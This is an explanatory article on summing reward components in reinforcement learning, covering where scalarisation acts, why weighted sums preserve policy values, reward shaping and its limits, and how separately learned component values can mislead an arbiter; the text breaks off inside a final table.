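# Adding Reward Components into a Single Reward: What Is Preserved and What Is Lost

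## What does it mean to turn two rewards into one?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring its actions in some environment. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. Designers usually care about more than one thing. For example, they may want a robot to finish its task and to avoid damaging the furniture. They can write a separate reward for each concern, but most training methods accept only one number per step, so designers commonly add the rewards together. This is called additive scalarisation.

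### The decision process with one reward

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the current state and action.

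A delivery robot's state is its position, what it carries and what is in its path. Its actions include driving on, slowing down and handing over a parcel. A policy is a rule that determines which action, or mix of actions, the robot takes in each state.

The discount factor shrinks a reward's weight with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its face value and a reward two steps away for 81%. The discounted sum of the rewards along one run is the return:

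G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t. Chance can enter through the environment or through the policy itself, so the same policy may produce different returns on different days. The value of a policy from a given state is its expected return from there. The Q-value is the same quantity after a given first action.

With one reward, we can tell which policy is best from any given state by comparing values, since one policy's value is always higher than, lower than, or equal to another's. Roijers and colleagues also cite a classical theorem that in the discounted setting with a single reward, there is always an optimal policy that chooses each action based only on the current state, without randomness.

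### The reward as a pair

Now let the robot receive two numbers at each step, r1 for deliveries and r2 for care. Each is a component reward, and the pair (r1, r2) is the reward vector. Suppose that on one run the robot first hands over a parcel, then slows down for a dog, then edges past a rack of glassware without touching it, and that the rewards are

(2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3).

The return is now a pair as well, with 2 for deliveries and 0 + 0.9·1 + 0.81·3 = 3.33 for care. If the designer adds the two components at each step instead, the robot receives the stream 2, 1, 3.

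Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, define a multi-objective Markov decision process with the same six parts as a single-objective one, except that the reward function produces a vector with one entry per objective.

That change means policies can no longer always be ranked. Say that policy A has the value vector (10, 4) and policy B has (7, 8). A delivers more and B is more careful, and the numbers alone do not determine which is better. As Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, value vectors give only a partial ordering, so some pairs of policies have a clear winner and others don't. The Pareto front is the set of achievable value vectors that can't be improved in one component without a loss in the other. To choose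 between A and B, someone has to state how many deliveries a unit of care is worth.

A scalarisation function is a rule f that turns a vector of numbers into one real number. Much of the literature calls it a utility function. The simplest additive case is the plain sum, f(r1, r2) = r1 + r2. The general case is the weighted sum, w1·r1 + w2·r2, with fixed weights. B beats A by 15 to 14 on the plain sum, but A wins by 24 to 22 if the weight on deliveries is doubled. Roijers and colleagues require positive weights that add up to 1. This total only sets the scale. For example, weights of one half each give half the plain sum, and halving every score does not change the ranking.

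Many scalarisation functions aren't additive. Unlike a sum, the minimum, f(r1, r2) = min(r1, r2), counts only the lower component, so it favours balance between the two.

### Three places where the function can act

Choosing f is only half of the decision. The designer must also choose what to apply it to, and there are three candidates.

The function can act on each one-step reward, before anything accumulates. The agent then maximises the expected discounted sum of the resulting single rewards. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits things. Injury risk grows faster than the force of an impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one violent crash, so it makes sense to convert each impact into harm separately.

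The function f can act on the return of each run. The agent totals each component over the run, then applies f to the totals. The designer averages the results over runs to get the expected scalarised return, or ESR. ESR suits a patient who will go through a treatment once and live with that outcome, whatever the average patient gets.

Alternatively, f can act on the vector of expected returns, after the averaging over runs. This gives the scalarised expected return, or SER. Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to illustrate the difference between SER and ESR. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days make up for late ones and only the average journey matters, so SER is the right criterion. If every late arrival brings a fine, each journey matters individually, so the commuter should plan by ESR.

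These can give different values, as a two-step decision process from Vamplew and Foale shows. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent chooses between an action that gives (0, 4) and one that gives (4, 0), and the run ends. Suppose there is no discounting, f is the minimum, and the agent tosses a coin at the second step. Every reward contains a zero, so the step-by-step minimum is always 0. Half of the runs end with totals of (4, 4), whose minimum is 4, and the other half end with (8, 0) or (0, 8), whose minimum is 0, so the average is 2. The expected return vector is (4, 4), and its minimum is 4.

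| Where f acts | What the agent maximises | Coin-tosser's score, f = minimum | Coin-tosser's score, f = sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one-step reward | E[ Σ γᵗ f(r(t)) ] | 0 | 8 |
| The return of each run (ESR) | E[ f( Σ γᵗ r(t) ) ] | 2 | 8 |
| The vector of expected returns (SER) | f( E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ] ) | 4 | 8 |

Here E is the expected value and r(t) is the whole reward vector at step t. Where the minimum is taken also changes which policies look good. Under SER, no policy beats the coin toss. Under ESR, an agent does better by checking the first step's reward and then picking the opposite one, because every run then ends on (4, 4) and scores 4. If the minimum is taken at each step, all policies tie at zero.

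The three places agree in the last column. For any weighted sum, the same policies are optimal in all three, because taking the sum before discounting and averaging gives the same result as taking it afterward.

Mertens and colleagues tried the three placements on a more realistic problem, scheduling a month of daily work for three employees of unequal skill who share three tasks of unequal toxicity. The components are the three workers' doses. Training by ESR produced a schedule that kept everyone's monthly total near the limit but exceeded the daily limit on some days. Training by SER rotated the two more skilled workers and left the least skilled one with the heavy exposure. When the function was applied to each day's dose, the agent mostly kept workers on the same tasks. This is thin evidence for the size of the effect, and Mertens and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.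 Each criterion had its own learning algorithm and only three random seeds, and the day-by-day version also used a different harm curve, with a daily threshold instead of a monthly one. The two-step process above shows the logical point more clearly.

### Why standard algorithms scalarise at each step

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which computes values recursively. In words, the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows:

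V(s) = E[ r + γ·V(s′) ]

This lets an algorithm learn from single steps, without waiting for whole runs to finish. But Roijers and colleagues stress that the equation holds only if the return is a sum of per-step rewards. When f acts on each one-step reward, any f meets that condition, including the minimum, because each step produces one number and the return is the discounted sum of those numbers. Mertens and colleagues accordingly describe applying f at each step as the default in ordinary single-reward learning.

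The recursion fails when a non-linear f is applied to the whole return, because future decisions can no longer be separated from past rewards. In the two-step process, the best second action depends on the reward from the first step. The agent is in the same state whatever that reward was, so that state has no single best action. A known fix is to add a running total of the rewards so far to the state. Roijers and colleagues warn that the number of states can then grow until the problem is intractable. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent also needs its reward signal after training to keep the total up to date, a practical problem that earlier work had overlooked. A robot whose rewards came from thermal cameras and motion capture in a laboratory may have neither in a customer's kitchen.

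So anyone who wants to use off-the-shelf algorithms has a strong reason to produce one number per step. Adding is the easiest way, and with an additive f the designer doesn't have to decide which of the three criteria is right.

### How common the practice is

Combining several rewards into one is very common. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual workflow using the example of a water reservoir. The engineer adds together a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power generated at each step, and a negative reward for each step in which farmers are short of water. The engineer then trains an agent, watches what it does, adjusts the numbers and trains again. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind and object that it leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that others, such as a government, should decide.

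The most familiar combination is probably a task reward minus a penalty for energy use. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a particle that must travel along a line to a goal. The first reward component is −1 at every step until the particle arrives, and the second is minus the size of its acceleration, a stand-in for fuel use. With all the weight on time, the best policy is to accelerate for half the distance and brake for the other half. As weight moves to fuel, the particle coasts for a stretch between accelerating and braking. With all the weight on fuel, the best policy is to stay put.

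HalfCheetah, a standard benchmark in which a simulated body learns to run, has the same structure. It normally gives users a single reward, which MO-Gymnasium splits into one component for running forward and one for control cost. According to MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah* page, adding these components with weights 1.0 and 0.1 recovers the original reward. Users can change both weights in the single-reward version, as documented on Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page.

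In safety research, the second component is often a penalty for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent r − β·d at each step, where r is the task reward, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline state, and β weights the penalty. They want an agent that walks around a vase when the shortcut would break it, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. A hard ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette however large its reward. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few steps saved by going through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette. The components are added so that a large enough gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

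In reinforcement learning for language models, a run is one written answer, and the reward usually comes at the end. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its R1-Zero model on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward, for a correct final answer, and a format reward, for placing the reasoning between designated tags. For the later R1 model, the company added a third term directly to the total: the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This term slightly lowered the model's performance, which the developers accepted because it also made the text easier to read.

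Other groups weight the parts unequally. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good format, so an answer can score 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 or 0. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Logic-RL and DeepScaleR as projects that also include format in the reward. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. The survey notes that nobody had rigorously tested whether the format term helps, which suggests that people add it partly out of habit.

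In each of these cases, the designer had pairs of rewards in mind, such as the robot's (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3), but the learning algorithm receives only their sums, 2, 1, 3. Which facts about the two original reward streams still hold, or can be recovered, when only the sums are left?

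## What is preserved when rewards are summed before discounting?

For any fixed policy, the value of the summed reward equals the sum of the component values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves this for Q-values and any finite number of weighted components. An agent that receives only the stream 2, 1, 3 can't tell how much of each reward came from deliveries and how much from care, but the total it learns to predict is correct.

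### The proof

Suppose two reward components, r1 and r2, have weights w1 and w2. For a fixed policy, state s and first action a, E is the average over all runs that start in s with action a and then follow the policy. Q1 and Q2 are the policy's Q-values when the only reward is r1 or r2, respectively, and Q is its Q-value when the reward is w1·r1 + w2·r2.

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ·(w1·r1(t) + w2·r2(t)) ] | Definition of the Q-value |
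| = E[ Σ (w1·γᵗ·r1(t) + w2·γᵗ·r2(t)) ] | Distributivity |
| = E[ w1·Σ γᵗ·r1(t) + w2·Σ γᵗ·r2(t) ] | Regrouping the terms by component |
| = w1·E[ Σ γᵗ·r1(t) ] + w2·E[ Σ γᵗ·r2(t) ] | Linearity of expectation |
| = w1·Q1(s, a) + w2·Q2(s, a) | Definition of the component Q-values |

Distributivity means that a number multiplying a sum multiplies every term in it. It applies here because the components share a discount factor; if their factors differed, no single γᵗ would multiply the whole sum. Linearity of expectation means that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the quantities are correlated, as when a robot delivers more on days when it takes less care.

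Averaging over the first action gives the same equation for state values. The plain sum is the case w1 = w2 = 1. The policy must be the same on both sides. The best policy for deliveries usually differs from the best policy for care, so the highest total one policy can reach may be lower than the sum of the two separate maxima.

The robot's short run shows the regrouping in numbers, with γ = 0.9. Every entry below already includes its discount.

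| Step | Deliveries | Care | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Total | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

Discounting and summing each component's column separately gives returns of 2 and 3.33, which total 5.33. Adding the two rewards at each step first gives the stream 2, 1, 3, whose return is also 2 + 0.9·1 + 0.81·3 = 5.33. With the weight on deliveries doubled, the first method gives 4 + 3.33 = 7.33, and the second gives the stream 4, 1, 3, whose return is also 7.33.

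Since the equality holds for every policy, the summed reward also ranks policies correctly by their weighted component values. For example, policy B keeps its lead of 15 to 14 over policy A. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that because the component Q-values don't include the weights, someone who knows those Q-values for a policy can calculate its value under any other weights without re-estimating anything.

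The theorem restricts how the components combine but not the components themselves. For example, a care reward can fall with the square of the robot's speed, or drop sharply when the robot comes within ten centimetres of the glassware.

### Why the rewards must be bounded and the future discounted

For a run with finitely many steps, regrouping the terms is always legitimate. For an endless run, both component returns have to settle on finite numbers first. They do if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. If no reward is ever larger than R in size, then the return can't be larger than

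R + γ·R + γ²·R + … = R/(1 − γ)

With R = 3 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 30.

Without discounting, the regrouping can fail. Suppose r1 is 1 and r2 is −1 at every step, forever. The summed reward is always 0, so its return is 0. But the component returns are plus infinity and minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. With γ = 0.9, the component returns are 10 and −10, which add up to 0, the return of the summed reward.

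Swapping the average over runs with the sum over time can cause a related problem. Suppose an undiscounted agent bets on fair coin tosses, starting with a stake of 1, doubling it after each loss and stopping at its first win. Every bet has an expected reward of 0, so the expected rewards add up to 0. But the agent eventually wins with probability 1 and is then exactly 1 ahead, so its expected return is 1. The stakes in this example have no upper limit. The discrepancy cannot occur when rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1.

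Undiscounted tasks (γ = 1) are still manageable if they end. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the usual conditions: there is a final state that the agent can't leave and that yields no further reward, and every policy reaches it with probability 1.

### Why ordinary algorithms apply unchanged

Each component value satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

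V1(s) = E[ r1 + γ·V1(s′) ]

V2(s) = E[ r2 + γ·V2(s′) ]

Adding the two lines, and writing V for V1 + V2, gives

V(s) = E[ (r1 + r2) + γ·V(s′) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with r1 + r2 as the reward, and it has only one bounded solution. If there were two, and the largest gap between them at any state were d, the equation would imply that d is at most γ·d. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0. An algorithm that solves the equation for the summed reward therefore finds V1 + V2 without using V1 or V2 individually.

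Summing the reward components at each step requires no change to the learning algorithm, and the same is true of any other rule applied at each step, such as taking the minimum. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) states that if a function g transforms each reward before learning, all the standard convergence results still hold as long as g is bounded. Convergence alone is therefore no reason to choose addition over another rule. With addition, the learned value is also the sum of the component values.

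Many agents that seem to have a single reward already rely on this. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, adds a bonus at each step for keeping the choice of action partly random, so that the agent does not settle on one behaviour too early. When MacGlashan and colleagues split such an agent's rewards into components, they treat that bonus as one more component in the sum.

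Much depends on the average of a sum being equal to the sum of the averages. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives Bellman-style equations for other ways of combining a run's rewards, such as taking the largest. The largest reward has a simple recursion, since it is the larger of the reward now and the largest reward later. But the expected maximum can differ from the maximum of the expected rewards. If each of two steps independently gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the expected reward is 5 at both steps, so the maximum of the expected rewards is 5. The expected maximum is 7.5, because three runs in four contain at least one 10. According to Tang and colleagues, a method from 2006 substituted one of these quantities for the other, and in effect optimised the wrong one.

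### Only weighted sums have this property

Could some cleverer scalarisation function also give the same result before and after discounting? Consider a run of two steps with reward vectors x and then y. Applying f at each step gives f(x) + γ·f(y), and applying it to the return gives f(x + γ·y). Suppose these agree for all vectors x and y, with γ above 0:

f(x + γ·y) = f(x) + γ·f(y)

Set both x and y to the zero vector. The equation becomes f(0) = f(0) + γ·f(0), so f(0) must be 0.

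Setting only x to zero gives f(γ·y) = γ·f(y), since f(0) = 0. The original equation then becomes f(x + γ·y) = f(x) + f(γ·y). Any vector z equals γ·y when y = z/γ, so f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z) for all x and z, which means that f is additive.

An additive f splits into one part per component, because f(r1, r2) = f(r1, 0) + f(0, r2). Each part is an additive function of one number, so it satisfies Cauchy's functional equation. Multiplying its input by any rational number therefore multiplies its output by the same number. If f is also continuous, each part's values at rational numbers determine all its other values, so the part must have the form w·r. A continuous additive f is therefore a weighted sum, f(r1, r2) = w1·r1 + w2·r2.

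Instead of continuity, the argument can assume only that each part never decreases when its component increases. Almost any sensible scalarisation function meets this condition. Georg Hamel used the axiom of choice to prove in 1905 that infinitely many other solutions exist, but they are of no use for scoring a robot because their graphs come arbitrarily close to every point in the plane and nobody can write one down explicitly.

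Summing the minimum reward component at each step can give a different result from taking the minimum component of the return. Suppose the reward vectors are (1, 0) and then (0, 1), without discounting. The minimum is 0 at both steps, so the step-by-step score is 0. The return is (1, 1), whose minimum is 1. The minimum satisfies f(0) = 0 and f(γ·y) = γ·f(y). It fails only the additivity condition, because when f is applied to the totals, a reward at one step can make up for a zero in the same component at another step.

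The converse is about equal numbers, but a designer may need only equal rankings. The function f(r1, r2) = r1 + r2 + 5 fails the condition f(0) = 0. Does the extra 5 change the rankings?

### Adding a constant to every step

That depends on whether the agent can influence how long the run lasts. On an endless run, adding c to every reward adds c + γ·c + γ²·c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return. With c = 5 and γ = 0.9, every policy gains exactly 50, and the policy order stays as it was. (Learning may become harder in practice, since the differences between actions are now small compared with the values the agent has to estimate.)

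The same is true if every run has the same fixed length. *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, from the Technical University of Munich, includes this as a proof exercise for a task with rewards of +1 for the goal, −1 for hitting the edge of the world and 0 otherwise. With the length fixed, only the differences between these rewards matter, not whether each is positive or negative.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best when the policy affects the episode's length. Suppose the robot can finish its round in two steps for an undiscounted total of 5, or in six steps for a total of 3. If we add 1 to each step's reward, the short round is worth 7 and the long one 9, so the robot learns to take the long round. If we add −1 instead, the totals are 3 and −3, and the short round wins by more than before. With discounting, adding c to each step's reward increases the return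 of a T-step run by c·(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which still depends on T.

Sometimes this is the purpose of the constant. In Friedman and Fontaine's particle task, the reward of −1 at every step until arrival is a constant offset that affects behavior only through the length of the run. Simulated walking tasks use a positive constant instead. MacGlashan and colleagues list a constant "alive bonus" among the components of Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. In such tasks the bonus stops if the run ends early, so the agent gets more reward by staying upright.

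The effect can also be accidental. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of the task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone does not accumulate, though it can still change which run scores best.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add a component that they don't care about for its own sake. If the real reward comes only at a distant goal, an agent may wander for a long time before it finds anything to learn from, so the designer adds small rewards for progress. This is usually called reward shaping.

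Shaping can go badly wrong. Klassen describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

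Klassen's slides simplify the problem to a row of positions. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so moving forward and then back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, repeating this enough times gives more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping reward that is free of this problem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra component for a move from s to s′ is

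F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential earns a reward, and moving back incurs a corresponding penalty. In the row of positions, a move back now incurs an extra penalty of 3, which cancels the bonus of 3 for the move forward, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did originally.

The general proof is a telescoping sum. Let the run pass through states s0, s1, s2 and so on. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

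[γ·Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [γ²·Φ(s2) − γ·Φ(s1)] + [γ³·Φ(s3) − γ²·Φ(s2)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, so after T steps only γᵀ·Φ(sT) − Φ(s0) remains (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀ·Φ(sT) approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s0), which depends only on the starting state.

By the linearity theorem, the value of r + F is the value of r plus the value of F. Every policy's value therefore changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), and its Q-values change from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every policy and action in a given state, the order of policies stays the same and the optimal policies stay optimal. Klassen concludes that a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original one. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

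Suppose the robot passes through states with potentials 0, 5 and 10 and finishes in a state with potential 0, with γ = 0.9. The shaping rewards are 4.5, 4 and −10, and their discounted sum is 4.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = 0. If the robot turns back once, so that the potentials run 0, 5, 0, 5, 10, 0, the rewards are 4.5, −5, 4.5, 4 and −10. Their discounted sum is again 0, so the detour adds no shaping reward overall.

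#### When the run ends

The potential at the finish had to be 0. If a run stops in a state with some other potential, the return keeps the term γᵀ·Φ(sT), which depends on where the policy ended up. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that this affects practically all training, because real algorithms cut runs off after some number of steps. A later cut-off makes the term matter less. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

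The known fix, from a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ, is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. But *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only at the goal. With zero potential at the end, all runs from the same start that miss the goal have the same return, no matter how close they came. The paper therefore leaves the final potentials as they are and gives up the exact guarantee.

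A constant offset is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), the shaping reward is c at every step, which explains why an offset is harmless on an endless run. When a run ends, the zero-potential rule requires a final shaping reward of c/(1 − γ), which equals the discounted sum of c at every step forever. An ordinary offset doesn't include this final reward, so the length of the run matters.

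#### How far the guarantee reaches

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without knowledge of the transitions and the original reward, only a shaping reward that is a potential difference is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Other shaping rewards may still preserve them in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

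Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved a counterpart of the theorem for agents whose objective also rewards staying close to a reference policy. Their proof, in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assumes bounded potentials and γ below 1.

Attempts to extend the guarantee have had mixed results. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method was claimed to convert any Markovian reward into a potential-based form, but that a 2022 paper showed the conversion can change the optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the classical theorem assumes a fixed potential, whereas many current systems revise their shaping signals during training. If the potential of s1 changes between the step that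 adds it and the step that subtracts it, the two terms in the telescoping sum no longer cancel. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* does not claim the guarantee for its generated rewards, because they don't have the required form and may include penalties for standing still.

The shaping component can't change which policy is best, but it acts as a first guess about how good each state is. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are set from the potential. The ideal guess is the state's optimal value, which makes the optimal shaped value 0 everywhere. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy.

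*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason et al., 2017) examines shaping applied to a reward vector. If each component has its own potential, the telescoping argument applies to each one separately, and all value vectors from a given state shift by the same amount. A weighted sum then ranks policies as before, but the minimum may rank them differently. Suppose shaping adds 10 to the care value of both policies, so that A moves from (10, 4) to (10, 14) and B from (7, 8) to (7, 18). On the plain sum, B still leads by one point, 25 to 24. On the minimum, B led 7 to 4 before shaping, and A now leads 10 to 7.

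## What information does the sum destroy, and does separate learning keep it?

Many different reward vectors have the same sum. Take the delivery robot's run from before, with rewards (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3), and swap the two components at every step:

(0, 2), (1, 0), (3, 0)

Both runs give the stream 2, 1, 3 and the return 5.33. The first run earned 2 for deliveries and 3.33 for care, and the second earned 3.33 for deliveries and 2 for care. Infinitely many other runs give the same stream and return, because adding any number k to one component and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged.

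This loss doesn't matter if the only goal is the highest total, but it does if the designer also wants to know, for example, whether the robot earned a 3 by handing over a parcel or by avoiding the glassware.

The designer also can't re-weight the components in old data. If deliveries should now count double, the original run is worth 7.33 and the swapped run 8.66, but the designer can't calculate either figure from the summed rewards 2, 1, 3.

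A fall in one component can also go unnoticed. If a software update moves the robot's average returns from (10, 4) to (12, 2), the return for care has halved, but the total is still 14.

Logging the components, or logging states and actions in enough detail to recompute the rewards later, avoids all of this. But neither log splits up the values the agent has already learned, which are predictions of future totals.

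### Sums that can be decoded

Some weighted sums let us recover the components. Suppose both rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M − 1. Then r1 + M·r2 works like a two-digit number in base M, with r2 as the first digit and r1 as the second. With M = 10, the vector (7, 4) becomes 47, and no other permitted vector does. But r2 then dominates, because one point of care outweighs the largest delivery reward available in a single step.

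Weights closer in size can also work. If r1 and r2 are digits, 10·r1 + 11·r2 gives a different total for every pair. The last digit of the total is r2, and subtracting 11·r2 and dividing by 10 gives r1. For example, (2, 0) becomes 20 and (0, 2) becomes 22. But this method requires exact whole numbers. If the rewards can take any real value, infinitely many vectors again give the same total, whatever the weights.

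Both codes also fail once rewards accumulate. Under r1 + 10·r2, an undiscounted total of 10 could come from one point of care or from ten points of deliveries spread over several steps. Q-values are averages of such totals, so they can't be decoded either. An agent that needs a prediction for each component has to learn each one separately.

### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a design that keeps the components apart during learning but still acts on their sum. It has one learner per component and a central arbiter that chooses the actions. For the robot, one step goes as follows:

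1. In state s, the delivery learner sends the arbiter its Q-value Q1(s, a) for every available action a. The care learner sends Q2(s, a).
2. The arbiter adds the two numbers for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. During training it occasionally takes a random action, so that the learners also get data on other choices.
3. The robot arrives in a new state s′. The delivery learner receives r1 and the care learner receives r2.
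4. The arbiter chooses the next action, a′, in the same way.
5. Each learner moves its old estimate Qi(s, a) towards ri + γ·Qi(s′, a′).

Step 5 is the Sarsa update, whose name lists its ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.

Russell and Zimdars consider it better for each learner to report its Q-values to an arbiter than to recommend an action. Suppose driving fast has Q-values of 10 for deliveries and 0 for care, driving slowly has 9 and 9, and stopping has 0 and 10. The delivery learner would recommend driving fast and the care learner would recommend stopping. The arbiter needs all the Q-values to find that driving slowly is the best compromise, with a total of 18 against 10 for either recommended action.

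Adding the two learners' targets gives

(r1 + r2) + γ·[Q1(s′, a′) + Q2(s′, a′)]

A single Sarsa learner would use this target for the summed reward. The two learners together therefore estimate the same total, and the split between deliveries and care remains available. According to Russell and Zimdars, the resulting policy is globally optimal.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that separate learning can recover the best policy's Q-values. The arbiter's action a′ maximises the sum of the learners' Q-values, so once the estimates settle, their sum satisfies the Bellman equation for the best policy, which has only one solution. The proof requires every learner to have access to the full state. This is a restriction because one attraction of decomposition is that a learner may need only part of the state. A learner for one parcel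 could ignore the other parcels, but then it couldn't predict what the arbiter will do about them.

### Why the learners must evaluate the executed policy

There is a tempting alternative to step 5. Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms for a single reward, moves the estimate towards

ri + γ·max Qi(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all next actions a′. With one reward this is fine, because the agent will in fact take the action with the highest Q-value. With separate learners, each maximum refers to that learner's own favourite action, which the arbiter may not choose.

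A small example shows how badly this can go. An agent stands between two exits. Leaving by the left exit pays (1, 0), leaving by the right exit pays (0, 1), and either one ends the run. Waiting pays (0, 0) and leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 0.9, the learners arrive at these Q-values:

| Action | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exit right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
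| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Learner 1 values waiting at 0.9 because the agent could exit left at the next step. Learner 2 values it at 0.9 because the agent could exit right. The agent can't do both, but the arbiter adds the two values and chooses to wait. The values are the same at every step, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

Each estimate is correct for a learner in full control, which could get 0.9 after waiting. Adding the estimates is a mistake because they belong to different policies, and the linearity theorem applies only to values of the same policy.

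The example is an instance of a general inequality. Write V* for the highest value that any policy achieves on the summed reward, and V1* and V2* for the highest achievable values of the two components. For any policy,

V(s) = V1(s) + V2(s) ≤ V1*(s) + V2*(s)

because no policy can beat the best one for a given component. This holds for every policy, including the best one for the sum, so

V*(s) ≤ V1*(s) + V2*(s)

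Here the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The two sides are equal only if some single policy is best for both components from that state. The overestimate does harm because it is not the same for every action. Waiting keeps both exits open, so its score is 1.8, double its true value of 0.9, while the scores for leaving are correct.

Laroche and colleagues generalize the example to exits with rewards r1 and r2. Waiting scores higher than leaving whenever γ·(r1 + r2) is larger than both r1 and r2. For equal rewards, any γ above 0.5 is enough, and for rewards of 3 and 1 the threshold is 0.75. They call such a state an attractor and compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. Unlike the donkey, which could save itself by tossing a coin, this agent isn't helped by randomness, because waiting scores strictly higher than leaving.

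Attractors can occur without a special waiting action. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with a wall to the south and three fruits arranged so that a step towards any one of them is a step away from the other two. Walking into the wall scores 3γ², and stepping towards a fruit scores γ + 2γ³. With γ = 0.9 these come to 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. Laroche and colleagues also prove that certain conditions rule attractors out. One is that no action ever sets any component back by more than a lost turn would. This can hold in scheduling problems but usually doesn't in navigation.

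The Sarsa update corrects the fault. Suppose the agent is waiting and each learner replaces its old estimate for waiting with the new target. Each estimate shrinks from 0.9 to 0.81, then to 0.73, and so on, because the policy being evaluated only waits. After six updates the estimates sum to 0.96, which is less than the value of leaving, so the arbiter leaves. If it leaves by the left exit, waiting becomes worth 0.9 to learner 1 and 0 to learner 2, and leaving still has the higher summed value.

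A third option is for every learner to evaluate a policy that acts completely at random. This policy is at least the same for all of them, so their values add up correctly.

| Policy that each learner evaluates | Score for waiting | Score for leaving | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own best policy | 1.8 | 1 | Waits for ever |
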